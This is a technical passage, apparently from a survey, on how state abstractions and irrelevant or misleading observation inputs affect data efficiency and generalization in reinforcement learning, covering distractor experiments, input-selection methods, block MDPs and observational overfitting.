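At d = 0.20, the sensor raises the payoff after both 64 and 256 tries of each action, and at 0.10 or below it lowers the payoff after both. At d = 0.15, it lowers the payoff after 64 tries and raises it after 256. An engineer who tests the sensor at d = 0.15 with 64 tries would therefore be right to discard it for that amount of data, even though it would help with 256.

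The four useless bits cause the harm at d = 0.15. A learner that received only the relevant bit would earn 0.639 after 64 tries. However, a bit that affects the payoffs can also do harm. At d = 0.05, the relevant bit changes the value of both actions but not which one is better, and adding it alone lowers the payoff from 0.598 to 0.588. In this one-step task the learner should ignore it, although an abstraction that preserves the optimal action values would have to keep it.

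### Letting the data decide

A designer usually doesn't know the size of the effect in advance. In ordinary machine learning, the standard approach is to hold back some data and see which version does best on it. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is harder for an agent that acts. The held-back runs record another policy's actions, and the new policy might have acted differently. One remedy is to use only the runs in which every action matches what the new policy would do. If the recorded actions were chosen at random from two options, only about one 20-step run in a million would qualify. Another remedy is to build a model from the held-back data and test the policy in it. But a model that distinguishes all states needs the data that the learner was trying to do without, and a model with fewer states requires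 choosing an abstraction first.

François-Lavet and colleagues could avoid the problem in the power-supply task because the weather and the household's consumption don't depend on what the agent does. This let them split the data by year, which few tasks allow. They trained on one year, used a second to choose among the resulting networks, and measured the chosen network's performance on a third.

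Jiang and colleagues propose a statistical test instead. It starts from their own bound on the loss of a single abstraction, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)²) × (Appr + Estm).

Appr, the approximation error, is ε_R + γR_max ε_T / (2(1 − γ)). It depends on how far the rewards (ε_R) and transition probabilities (ε_T) of individual states differ from those of the abstract state that contains them. Estm, the estimation error, is

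(R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (1/2n) × ln( 2|φ||A| / δ ) ),

where n is the number of tries of the least-tried action in any abstract state. Here |φ| enters the logarithm only as a factor and not as an exponent, so twice as many abstract states need only slightly more than twice the data. This matches the payoff example much better than the other bound does, although the price is an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ).

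The test compares a coarse abstraction with a finer one that splits some of its states:

1. Estimate the value of every action with the coarse abstraction.
2. For each state that the fine abstraction distinguishes, recompute these values with one step of bootstrapping from that state's own records.
3. If any recomputed value differs from the coarse one by at least twice the fine abstraction's estimation error, choose the fine abstraction. Otherwise stay with the coarse one.

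With little data, the threshold is high, so the test keeps the coarse abstraction. As data accumulate, the threshold falls, and real differences eventually exceed it. Jiang and colleagues prove that the abstraction chosen this way has a loss bound at most about 1/(1 − γ) times that of the better of the two. The guarantee extends to a longer series of increasingly fine abstractions, provided the test goes through them from coarse to fine. It holds even if none of the candidates is exact.

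The abstractions must be refinements of one another, so the test suits deciding whether to add one sensor but not choosing between two different ones. The test is also very cautious. With the relevant bit alone and d = 0.15, a difference of 0.15 exceeds the threshold only after about 550 tries of each action for each value of the bit, or 1,100 tries of each action in total. Yet the bit already improves the learner's payoff after 64. If the data lack even one action in one of the fine states, the threshold is infinite and the test keeps the coarse abstraction regardless of the other records.

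### A middling abstraction in Four Rooms

Abel measured the trade-off with abstractions of different sizes in one task. The agent must cross an 11-by-11 grid, divided by walls into four rooms, from the bottom left corner to the top right. A move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time. Abel's algorithm starts from an expert's policy and merges states so that an agent can still imitate the expert. A parameter β sets the weight of imitation against compression. At β = 0 the algorithm usually merges the whole grid into one state. At β = 1 it produces four abstract states, roughly one for each direction in which the expert moves, and at β = 20 it produces many more.

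Abel then had Q-learning learn the task from scratch with these abstractions, using values of β from 0.01 to 100 and running each experiment 25 times. After 100 episodes, the agent with β = 1 had earned the most, ahead of agents with either more or less compression. After 1,000 episodes, Q-learning without abstraction had overtaken all of them, although it learned more slowly than the agent with β = 1.

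The result fits the theory. Four states that each stand for a direction preserve little more than the best action, so they belong to the last type in the table, the one without a guarantee. They speed up learning early on but limit it later. The experiment does not show that an agent could find such an abstraction by itself, because the algorithm built it from the behavior of an expert that already knew the optimal policy and followed it except for 5% random moves. Abel also cites a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that finding the most compact abstraction is NP-hard.

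### Small abstract spaces and the cost of finding them

Two papers from 2026 extend this theory. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) study agents that train on small versions of a task and then face larger ones. Their example is the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid. The agent never observes its position, only whether its last move took it closer to the goal (warm) or farther away (cold). It trains from starting points within three steps of the goal and must then find the goal from much farther away.

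An agent that observed its position and memorized the best move for each cell would have learned nothing about the distant cells. The agent with the poorer observation can reduce its history to one of eight directions of movement, which work at any distance. More generally, a POMDP has infinitely many histories, and an agent meets only finitely many of them in training. If it stores a separate decision for each one, the bound on its loss depends mainly on how often it will meet a history it has never seen. If it sorts all histories into a small number of abstract states, it can learn a good decision for each state. Mustakim and Lehnert derive a bound on the loss in the larger task that is lower when there are fewer abstract states, even if the starting points in training and testing never overlap.

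They suggest that this kind of generalization requires a small, finite set of abstract states. That seems too strong, because proving it would require a lower bound on the loss, and theirs is an upper bound. Their comparison also assumes an agent that memorizes. A neural network that received its coordinates relative to the goal could learn a rule such as "reduce the larger distance", which also works everywhere.

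Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, work out what an abstraction costs an agent that explores while it learns. They measure its regret, the total reward that it loses over K episodes compared with an agent that knows the optimal policy. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, T = HK the total number of steps, S the number of states, X the number of abstract states and A the number of actions. For a standard exploration method, the regret grows at most in proportion to

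ε_rep K + H√(XAT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The second term is the cost of learning, and the abstraction shrinks it because X replaces S. The first term is a fixed toll for every episode. Its size ε_rep limits the value that an agent can lose in one episode by merging states with different rewards or transitions. They also prove that, in the worst case, no agent that acts through the abstraction can avoid such a toll.

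The reward lost while learning grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The reward lost to the abstraction's error grows faster, so it eventually outweighs the benefit of faster learning unless the abstraction is exact. If the two bounds are set equal, the crossover comes after a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε_rep², so an abstraction with half the error stays worthwhile for four times as long. The same pattern appears in Abel's Four Rooms, where the abstraction was ahead after 100 episodes and behind after 1,000.

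The results above assume that the agent is given its abstraction. Kandemir and Çelikok show that the saving disappears if the agent must choose from all possible ways of grouping the states. In the worst case, regret then grows at least as √(HST), where S is the full number of states. Their result for GOLF, an existing algorithm that judges candidate abstractions by how well they predict value, shows why. For tasks in which each observation belongs to exactly one hidden state, its regret grows at most as H²√(XAT(ln|Φ| + XA)), where |Φ| is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, ln|Φ| is about 7, which is negligible. But there are 100^10,000 ways to sort 10,000 states into 100 groups. The logarithm of that number is about 46,000, which is more than the number of states, so a small abstraction saves data only if prior knowledge has already narrowed the choice.

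Some recent methods score a candidate abstraction by how well it predicts its own next abstract state, which favors abstractions that are too coarse. An abstraction that merges everything into one state predicts the next abstract state perfectly, so more data never lowers its score. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent using this criterion can keep an abstraction that merges states with different best actions, and lose a constant amount of reward in every episode. GOLF avoids this problem because all its candidates have to predict the same thing, the return.

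## Irrelevant inputs in deep reinforcement learning

Each useless bit in an observation halves the data per context for a learner that keeps separate records for every context. Deep reinforcement learning could be much less sensitive to irrelevant inputs, because it computes values and actions with neural networks, which apply what they learn from one observation to similar ones. A network can even learn to give a useless input no weight, so that the input does no harm, but how well networks do this varies widely between experiments.

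### How a distractor does harm

Like the learner in Gözel's control problem, many deep methods have an actor that shifts its actions in the direction that raises a critic's value estimate. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard method in most of the experiments below, works this way and also rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied.

Distractors make the critic's estimates noisier. Suppose the true values are a weighted sum of d independent, normally distributed inputs, and a critic of the same form fits its weights to n returns whose random error has variance σ². The expected squared error of its estimates is σ²d/(n − d − 1). With 1,000 returns and 6 inputs, this is 0.006σ². Adding 100 distractors raises it to 0.119σ², about twenty times as much. The actor adjusts to these errors, so its actions begin to vary with inputs that don't matter, and a critic that bootstraps copies the errors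 into its next training targets. Neural networks can fit pure random noise, which is one reason Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *MDP Playground*, a testbed for learning agents, expected irrelevant features to lower performance.

Distractors also take up capacity. Suppose a task has 6 true inputs and 100 distractors of similar size. Because the weights are random at the start of training, the distractors supply 100/106, or 94%, of the variation that each first-layer unit receives. Training has to shrink the weights on the distractors or strengthen the others before the later layers get a clear signal.

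Some distractors harm learning more than random noise does because they correlate with the agent's progress. For example, a clock or counter rises during an episode as the remaining reward falls, so the critic can predict much of the return from it without learning which actions lead to reward.

Irrelevant inputs can also harm agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The model is trained to minimize prediction error, and most of what there is to predict may have nothing to do with the task. Suppose an observation consists of the agent's position, with variance 1, and ten independent background signals, each with variance 4, and the model's summary has room for only ten of these eleven numbers. Omitting the position adds a squared error of 1, while omitting a background signal adds 4. The model with the lowest error therefore keeps all ten background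 signals and omits the position.

AIhub's *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control* (2022) analyzes a related objective, which makes the current summary and action as informative as possible about the next summary. The resulting summary should preserve everything predictable in the state, even a clock on the wall. Kandemir and Çelikok proved that the opposite error is also possible, where a summary merges too much.

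### Adding pure noise

The simplest distractor is an input that is a new random number at every step. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) added such inputs to four simulated walking tasks and trained for a million steps. On Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 true inputs, SAC failed to learn a decent policy when 90% of the observation was noise. On the three simpler bodies it failed at 98%, which means 833 noise inputs for a body with 17 true ones.

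Their remedy changes only the connections between the observation and the first layer. That layer starts with a random fifth of its usual connections. Every 1,000 steps, the network drops the weakest 5% of them and grows the same number in random places. Connections to useful inputs tend to strengthen and survive, so they accumulate without anyone labeling which inputs are useful. With this change, SAC on Humanoid with 90% noise did about as well as ordinary SAC without noise. The method also coped with 98% noise on the simpler bodies, but beyond 90% it too struggled on Humanoid. Both networks received the same information, so the standard one failed because of how it learned.

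A larger study, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), found milder effects. It compared seven methods in 370 combinations of task and distraction, with training runs of about two million steps. In 20 tasks whose observations were lists of numbers, returns fell only moderately as the number of noise inputs rose from 2 to 128. The two studies don't conflict, because Grooten and colleagues added far more noise, up to 99% of the observation, and trained for half as long.

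Luo and colleagues mainly studied a family of methods that are supposed to filter out distractors. These methods train the network so that the distance between its summaries of two observations reflects how different the rewards and later situations are. In theory, the strictest version of this distance is zero for two observations that differ only in the background. To test whether the practical versions filter out distractors, Luo and colleagues compared the distance between summaries of observations that differ only in noise with the distance between summaries of randomly chosen observations.

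Used alone, the distance objective filtered out some noise, but less than training the network to predict its own next summary. Adding the distance objective to this self-prediction generally brought no further improvement. Self-prediction therefore worked well in these tasks, although it can fail in Kandemir and Çelikok's worst case.

Much of the remaining gain came from layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a common size. On a task of turning an object with a simulated finger, it raised the return of DeepMDP, a method that predicts rewards and its own next summary of its observations, from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. It raised SAC's return from 178 to 496 on the same task but lowered it from 635 to 535 on a running task. An irrelevant input may therefore do much more harm in one implementation than in another that differs by a single operation.

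In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) tested agents that learn from camera images, varying the camera position, object colors and background video in six simulated tasks. Without distractions, the best learner averaged 836 out of 1,000 after 500,000 steps. Returns fell as the distractions grew, even for agents that had trained with them. Combining distractions led to lower returns than multiplying their separate effects would predict. For instance, if two distractions each leave 80% of the return, multiplication predicts 64% for both together.

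Some visual distractions matter little. Luo and colleagues found that gray video backgrounds, a popular test for filtering methods, were not much harder for SAC than plain ones. They were surprised to find that random noise in every background pixel was the hardest.

### Distractors that resemble the true inputs

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, found that the most damaging distractors behaved like real signals. They added distractors to six simulated control tasks whose observations list the positions and speeds of a body's parts. The distractors did not affect the true state, the rewards or the results of actions, so the achievable value stayed the same.

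The experiments used three kinds of distractor. The first kind drifted or oscillated on its own. The second did the same, but with the scale, variance and persistence over time of the true inputs. The third depended only on time, but rose and wobbled over the episode like the reward of a body learning to run. The setting with 6 distractors contained only the first kind, while the settings with 50 and 100 contained all three, with more than half of the distractors being of the second kind.

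SAC trained for 300,000 steps, with five runs per setting. Its average returns, out of 1,000, were:

| Task | Number of true inputs | True inputs only | 6 distractors | 50 distractors | 100 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah_run | 17 | 472 | 508 | 113 | 63 |
| reacher_hard | 6 | 925 | 748 | 12 | 8 |
| walker_walk | 24 | 785 | 857 | 902 | 414 |

On reacher_hard, where an arm must touch a small target, 50 distractors eliminated almost all of the return. On walker_walk, 50 distractors did no harm. SAC scored higher with them, but its runs with only the true inputs varied too much (a standard deviation of 128) for this to be evidence of a benefit. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ratio of distractors to true inputs predicts the damage better than the number of distractors alone. In a finer sweep, the return fell roughly as a power of this ratio.

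The settings with 6 and 50 distractors differ in the kind of distractor as well as the number, so either could explain the sharp drop between them. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how much of the damage a larger network or longer training would repair. The choice of learner doesn't seem to explain the result, since TD3, a similar method, scored 142 on walker_walk with 100 distractors and 781 without any.

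Removing distractors helps only if they are what limits learning. On hopper_hop, where a one-legged body must hop forward, SAC scored about 0 with 50 distractors and only 6 with the true inputs alone. Liu and colleagues attribute this to failed exploration.

### Keeping only the inputs that respond

An engineer might try to remove distractors by keeping the inputs that correlate with the agent's actions. But correlation can rank a distractor above a true input. In a construction by Liu and colleagues, a hidden cause C influences both the action and a distractor, while a true input depends on the action:

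action = C + noise, distractor = C + noise, next true input = β × action + noise.

Suppose β is 1, C has variance 1, the noise terms in the action and the distractor each have variance 0.01, and the noise in the true input has variance 1. The distractor's correlation with the action is then 0.99, while the true input's is only 0.71. If the agent chooses its actions at random, independently of C, the distractor is no longer correlated with the action, but the true input still responds to it.

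Liu and colleagues call their method Interventional Boundary Discovery. It uses random actions in this way before training starts:

1. Record 80 runs of 200 steps with a simple scripted policy, and another 80 with actions drawn uniformly at random.
2. For each input and each run, compute the average size of its change over 1 step, over 5 steps and over 10 steps.
3. Use a statistical test to decide whether these averages differ between the scripted and the random runs, with a correction for the large number of tests.
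4. Keep the inputs for which they differ, hide the others, and train the learner as usual.

The recordings take 32,000 steps, about a tenth of the training that follows. SAC with the inputs this test kept scored 429, 479 and 436 on cheetah_run as the number of distractors increased, and 939, 929 and 907 on reacher_hard. By Liu and colleagues' count, it matched SAC with only the true inputs in 11 of the 12 settings. The largest gap was on a finger-spinning task, where it scored 587 and SAC with only the true inputs scored 775.

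Selection methods that use recorded correlations usually did worse than no selection. With 50 distractors on walker_walk, choosing the inputs that shared the most information with the actions gave a return of 129, against 902 for SAC with every input. Liu and colleagues gave these methods the number of true inputs. A method that must choose exactly that many leaves out one true input for every distractor it includes, so a wrong choice removes information as well as adding noise.

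On reacher_hard, a method that picked four true inputs and two distractors scored 28. Liu and colleagues blame the distractors, but the two missing inputs are a likelier cause. In the hardest version of the same task, their own test let in all six true inputs and about one distractor, and SAC still scored 907. If the missing inputs are the cause, a designer in doubt about an input should usually keep it, because a missing input lowers the achievable value and a single distractor does little harm.

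Liu and colleagues also built the hidden cause into three of the tasks. They scored the inputs each method selected from 0 to 1, with lower scores for including distractors or missing true inputs. When the cause influenced both the actions and 12 distractors, the score for selection by shared information fell from 0.92 to 0.40, while the score for their test stayed at about 0.95. They did not train policies in this experiment, so it shows only that the test chooses the right inputs.

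The test tends to miss inputs whose average level depends on the actions but whose step-to-step changes do not. It missed almost all of the inputs that Liu and colleagues built to have this property, and comparing average levels as well solved the problem. A more basic limit is that the criterion excludes inputs the agent can't influence, even when they are relevant. For example, the test would hide a traffic light from a driver, who must obey it. The method suits tasks in which the agent can influence everything relevant, as in Liu and colleagues' benchmark.

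### Sensible inputs that hurt

Designers usually add inputs because they expect them to help. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*, tested this expectation on a simulated spacecraft that must fly around another spacecraft and inspect 99 points on its surface. The agent always received its position and velocity. Earlier versions of the task added three inputs: the number of points inspected so far, the angle of the sun (which determines which points are lit), and the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points.

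They trained ten agents for each combination of these sensors, using five million steps of proximal policy optimization. The reward counts inspected points and subtracts a penalty for fuel:

| Added sensors | Total reward | Share of episodes with all points inspected | Fuel use (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 83% | 13.6 |
| Count | 3.26 | 4% | 56.3 |
| Sun angle | 7.55 | 16% | 8.2 |
| Arrow | 8.21 | 58% | 9.5 |
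| Sun angle and arrow | 9.32 | 71% | 3.2 |
| All three | 8.98 | 48% | 5.2 |

The count sensor hurt performance the most. Agents with only this sensor missed about nine points on average and used four times as much fuel as agents with no sensors, and the extra fuel accounts for most of their lost reward. Adding the count to the best pair of sensors also lowered the reward and the success rate. Without the count, agents with that pair earned more reward than agents with no sensors and used three-quarters less fuel. However, agents with no sensors were the most likely to inspect every point, so they would be the better choice if only completeness mattered.

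Hamilton and colleagues do not explain why the count hurts performance. A plausible reason is that it tracks progress without indicating where to fly next. Every inspected point earns the same reward, so the agent can tell from the count almost exactly how much reward is left. Agents with the sensor improved quickly at first, but in some configurations they stopped improving by two million steps.

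In *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) trained SAC on simulated walking and hopping bodies with different sets of inputs. Adding the body's height and velocity to the raw sensor readings clearly sped up learning, but adding the hopper's horizontal position slowed it considerably. How far the hopper has traveled makes no difference to how it should hop, but the number keeps growing as the agent improves, so the network keeps receiving unfamiliar values. Kim and Ha suspect that a harmful input must be deceptive enough to dominate early learning but irrelevant over longer horizons.

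An input that correlates with progress is not necessarily harmful. Kim and Ha also added the elapsed time, a frame counter, a running total of foot contacts and random numbers, and none had a noticeable effect. They found it hard to predict which inputs would do harm.

One procedure for selecting inputs adds a group of them, trains briefly, and keeps the group if the return improves. To remove useless inputs, it trains a policy while randomly blanking out inputs, then replaces one input at a time with random values from its usual range and drops that input if the return doesn't fall. This measures what a trained policy relies on, while the test by Liu and colleagues measures what the environment does. A policy that has wrongly come to depend on a distractor will do worse when the distractor is scrambled, so the procedure may keep the distractor.

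### The same information in another form

The form of an input alone can also make learning harder. In *Beyond Information Sufficiency*, Bhat, Suleymanova and Bellinger (2026) trained a six-jointed robot arm to reach for targets. They compared an observation expressed in terms of joints with one expressed as positions in space. Both had nine numbers and, in theory, equivalent information. The policy set the velocity of the hand in space. With the spatial observation, the success rate was more than 60 percentage points higher, and the policy also worked on the physical arm without further training. A policy that observes joint angles must first learn the arm's geometry before it can move the hand in the right direction.

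Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of the observations' form while keeping their information the same. They placed 32 noise inputs next to the true ones and multiplied the whole list by a fixed random matrix, so every number the agent received mixed signal and noise. The matrix has an inverse, so no information was lost. Making the noise stronger lowered returns moderately without mixing, but with mixing it caused a significant drop for all seven methods, even with layer normalization. A network can ignore a separate noise input by setting that input's weights to zero, but when the inputs are mixed it must find combinations in which the noise cancels. Testing each input separately would not help either, because every mixed input responds to the agent's actions.

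Changing the form of an observation can be harmless if the change is easy to undo. Hamilton and colleagues also switched the spacecraft's observations from coordinates centered on the inspected craft to coordinates centered on the agent, and the final reward hardly changed (9.32 against 9.37). They attribute this to the simplicity of the conversion, which is linear.

Enlarging the input can help even when it adds no information. Ota and colleagues (2020), in *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a separate network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Standard learners, including SAC, did better on simulated walking tasks when given this network's internal features, which were much longer than the original observation. The features are computed from the state, so they cannot raise the achievable value, and the whole gain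 comes from easier learning. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, since a longer input can make the relevant distinctions easier to compute.

### Decoding a small hidden state

Ideally, a learner would learn which small part of a rich observation matters, using no more data than if it had received only that part. The theory of "rich observations" describes when this is possible.

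*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *block MDP*, a model of an environment with a small number of hidden states. Each hidden state produces observations at random from a possibly infinite set, just as a robot's camera can produce countless slightly different images from one position. The crucial assumption is that no observation can come from two different hidden states, so there exists a perfect decoder, a function that maps every observation to its hidden state.

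If the agent knew the decoder, it could treat the task as an ordinary MDP with few states. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual guarantees on how much data it needs would then apply, with the number of hidden states in place of the number of observations. But the agent never observes the hidden states, so it has no labels from which to learn the decoder.

Du and colleagues create labels from the agent's own past. Their algorithm works through an episode one step at a time:

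1. It runs policies that reach each hidden state found for the previous step, and follows each with a random action.
2. It trains a network to predict, from the new observation, which previous state and action came before it.
3. It groups together observations that lead to similar predictions, and treats each group as a hidden state.
4. It estimates the probabilities of moving between groups and plans a policy that reaches each new one.

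Suppose the agent ends up in hidden state C every time it goes left from A, and half the time when it goes left from B, and that it cannot reach C in any other way. If all combinations of state and action are equally common, the best prediction for any observation of C is "A, left" with probability 2/3 and "B, left" with probability 1/3. In general, the best prediction for hidden state s′ is

b(s, a | s′) = p(s′ | s, a) / Σ p(s′ | s̃, ã),

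where p gives the transition probabilities and the sum runs over all previous states s̃ and actions ã. The image itself does not appear in this formula. Lighting and sensor noise depend only on the hidden state, so they carry no further information about how the agent got there. All images of C therefore receive the same prediction and end up in the same group.

When actions have deterministic outcomes, the algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to M²K²H log|G|, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here M is the largest number of hidden states at any step, K is the number of actions, H is the episode length and |G| is the number of candidate functions the network can represent. The number of possible observations does not appear in this expression.

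Du and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated combination lock with H steps, three hidden states per step and four actions, where only 2^H of the 4^H action sequences can lead to a reward. Each observation included H random bits. At H = 20, a random sequence leads to the reward about once in a million tries, and there are more than three million possible observations. The algorithm needed exponentially fewer episodes than Q-learning with simple random exploration, even though Q-learning observed the hidden state directly.

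### What the guarantee depends on

The result depends on several assumptions, and richer observations can become harmful again if any of them fails. Without the block assumption, two hidden states may produce the same observation, and the aliasing problems return.

The algorithm also needs hidden states to have different pasts. If a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, whatever it did before, the algorithm predicts the same past for both and merges them, even if the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Du and colleagues rule this out by requiring a minimum difference γ between the predictions for any two hidden states. In the general version, where actions have uncertain outcomes, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/γ². It also grows steeply if some hidden state is hard to reach.

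Finally, the set of candidate functions must contain the right ones, and its size enters the bound through log|G|. The dependence on the number of observations has moved into this term. Kandemir and Çelikok's result for GOLF showed that the saving disappears if nothing narrows down the candidates. *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022) also notes that the earlier algorithms fall short without prior knowledge of a set of functions that could contain the decoder. It studies how quickly a learner can estimate the decoder from data gathered under a fixed policy.

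### Ducks in the background

Block MDPs cover distractors such as sensor noise, which is drawn afresh at every step, but many real distractors evolve over time. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with a camera walking past a pond. The ducks in its images move continuously and are irrelevant to the task. In a block MDP, their arrangement must still be part of the hidden state because it affects the next image. With 100 positions for the agent and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, there are 100,000 hidden states. A bound that grows with the square of the number of hidden states is then a million times larger than it would be for the positions alone.

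Efroni and colleagues therefore split the hidden state into a part s that the agent can influence and an *exogenous* part ξ that it cannot. In an *exogenous block MDP*, the two parts evolve independently:

T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) × T(ξ′ | ξ).

They show that several established ways of summarizing observations fail here:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to tell real transitions from made-up ones. The ducks give the answer away, because they jump between two unrelated images. The network therefore learns to track them and creates a separate state for every arrangement.
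- One-step inverse dynamics trains a network to guess the action from two successive images. This ignores the ducks, but it can also ignore things that matter. If two corridors look alike up close, the network can guess the agent's moves without knowing which corridor it is in.
- Bisimulation groups states by their rewards and by what follows them. Until the agent finds its first reward, all states look equivalent, so the summary merges them all and is no help in exploring.

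The algorithm Predictive Path Elimination trains a network to predict the whole sequence of actions that led to an observation. At each step of the episode, it extends every sequence it has kept by every possible action, runs the extended sequences at random, and trains the network on the resulting observations. If the network assigns two sequences the same probability for practically every observation, they lead to the same place, and the algorithm drops one of them.

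The ducks drop out of this prediction for a simple reason. Let v be a sequence of actions and x an observation that shows the agent in state s and the ducks in arrangement ξ. The probability of x after v is

P(x | v) = q(x | s, ξ) × P(s | v) × P(ξ),

where q is the probability that this combination produces the image x. When Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each sequence, q and P(ξ) are the same for all sequences and cancel, which leaves P(s | v) / Σ P(s | v′). This works only because the agent fixes its actions in advance. If it reacted to the ducks, their arrangement would be evidence about its actions. Interventional Boundary Discovery relies on the same principle when it randomizes actions.

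The number of episodes grows as S²A²H ln(|F|SAH/δ), where S is the number of states that the agent can influence, A the number of actions, |F| the number of candidate functions and δ the allowed failure probability. It does not depend on the number of images or duck arrangements. If the reward depends on something the agent cannot influence, such as a traffic light, the agent can still explore with the sequences it has found and then learn a policy from the full observation.

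Efroni and colleagues tested this on a combination lock with ten actions and distracting bits that changed slowly. Their algorithm solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. Proximal policy optimization with an exploration bonus solved those of 5 and 10 steps, and methods based on contrastive learning, one-step inverse dynamics and bisimulation solved none within 500,000 episodes. The contrastive method learned an accurate decoder without the distracting bits, but the decoder's accuracy collapsed when they were present.

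Another experiment used a 7-by-7 grid world in which the agent received an image with five drifting colored ellipses. The algorithm made no harmful mergers after 200,000 episodes for each time step. That is a lot of experience for a task with at most 196 relevant states, so learning can take many episodes even when the number needed doesn't depend on the number of observations.

The guarantee also requires the agent's own movements to be almost deterministic. Their probabilities may differ from those of a deterministic system by at most 1/(4SH) in total, where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps per episode. With 100 states and 20 steps, the limit is 0.000125, so a robot that slips once in a hundred steps far exceeds it. Efroni and colleagues leave the general case open.

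Later work has relaxed other requirements. Liu and colleagues mention a method by Levine, Stone and Zhang that learns from one long run instead of many episodes. The method needs an upper limit on the number of hidden states and an environment where the past soon stops affecting the present. It also assumes separate, countable states, so applying it to continuous quantities such as joint angles would take substantial reworking.

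Liu and colleagues instead borrowed the underlying idea and selected inputs by how much they help to predict actions from observations three steps apart. This improved on the full input in three of four settings, but on reacher_hard it scored 28, against 925 with the true inputs. The proof by Efroni and colleagues requires actions to be fixed in advance, whereas the scripted policy used here depended slightly on the state. When a hidden cause influenced both actions and distractors, the quality of the selection fell from 0.87 to 0.73.

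## Cues that predict the right action in training and mislead afterwards

Some added inputs make learning easier because they predict the right action or the reward in every situation the learner meets in training. The learner comes to rely on them, and performance falls only once the policy is in use and the prediction no longer holds. Irrelevant inputs make learning harder, so their damage is visible during training.

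A prediction can fail because the environment changes, for instance when a robot trained at one table has to work at a higher one. It can also fail in an unchanged environment, because an expert's actions determine what the learner observes during training, while its own actions determine this afterwards. Both are cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations the learner meets in training and in use.

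### One task, many renderings

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 new ones. The reward was how far the character moved through the level. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard with its clock and background objects such as clouds. Both track progress, since the clock advances and the background slides backward as the character runs forward. Agents shown only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

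Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40. Removing the input helped even though the best possible policy could have ignored it.

Song and colleagues call this *observational overfitting*, and they built a family of tasks to isolate it. Every level has the same underlying MDP, with the same states, rewards and transitions. Level θ turns the state s into the observation

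φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The function h combines two parts, f(s) and g_θ(s), into an observation. The first part, f(s), is the same in every level and includes things like the character and the monsters. The second, g_θ(s), also depends on the state but looks different in every level, like the scenery. The *generalization gap* is the average return on the training levels minus the expected return over all levels. A policy that uses only f(s) does equally well in every level, so any gap comes from using g_θ(s).

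A small example shows why a learner uses both the cue that carries over to new levels and the one that doesn't. Suppose the state is a single number and the best action equals that number. Each level displays the number in two places, one shared by all levels and one unique to that level. The policy multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. With one training level, any two weights that sum to 1 give perfect actions. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights at the same rate until each reaches ½. In a new level, the second copy appears in a place whose weight is still zero, so the action is half as large as it should be.

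The shared weight receives updates from all n training levels and ends at n/(n + 1), so after training on ten levels, the policy's action on a new level is 91% of its correct size. A policy that received only the shared copy would be exactly right after training on one level.

Song and colleagues tested a control problem of this form, with 100 shared inputs and 1,000 level-specific ones. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. For a one-step version, they proved that gradient descent cannot remove the policy's dependence on those inputs.

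Larger networks reduced the gap between scores on training levels and new ones. They also memorized less when Song and colleagues gave policies only the level-specific part of the observation. A network with 600,000 parameters memorized 30 levels but not 50, one with 622,000 memorized 2 but not 5, and one with 823,000 could not memorize even 2. The networks that memorized least generalized best, both in these artificial tasks and in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Their advantage probably comes from their structure, since the first two networks are almost the same size. No network they tried on CoinRun closed the gap. After training on 100 levels, 16 networks scored 9 or 10 on those levels and between 2.5 and 6.5 on new ones. CoinRun also changes the layout of each level, so misleading scenery may not explain the whole gap.

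### Separating what a network extracts from how it acts

An agent that fails in a new setting may have lost the information it needs, or it may still have the information and respond to it wrongly. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the two failures separately. They divide an agent into an encoder ρ, which reduces an image to a short list of features, and a decision policy π, which chooses an action from those features. If V* is the best achievable value and V(ρ, π) is the value of the agent, then

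V* − V(ρ, π) = [V* − max_π′ V(ρ, π′)] + [max_π′ V(ρ, π′) − V(ρ, π)].

The first bracket is the *recognition regret*, the value that no decision policy could recover from these features. The second is the *decision regret*, the value lost because this decision policy is not the best one for these features.

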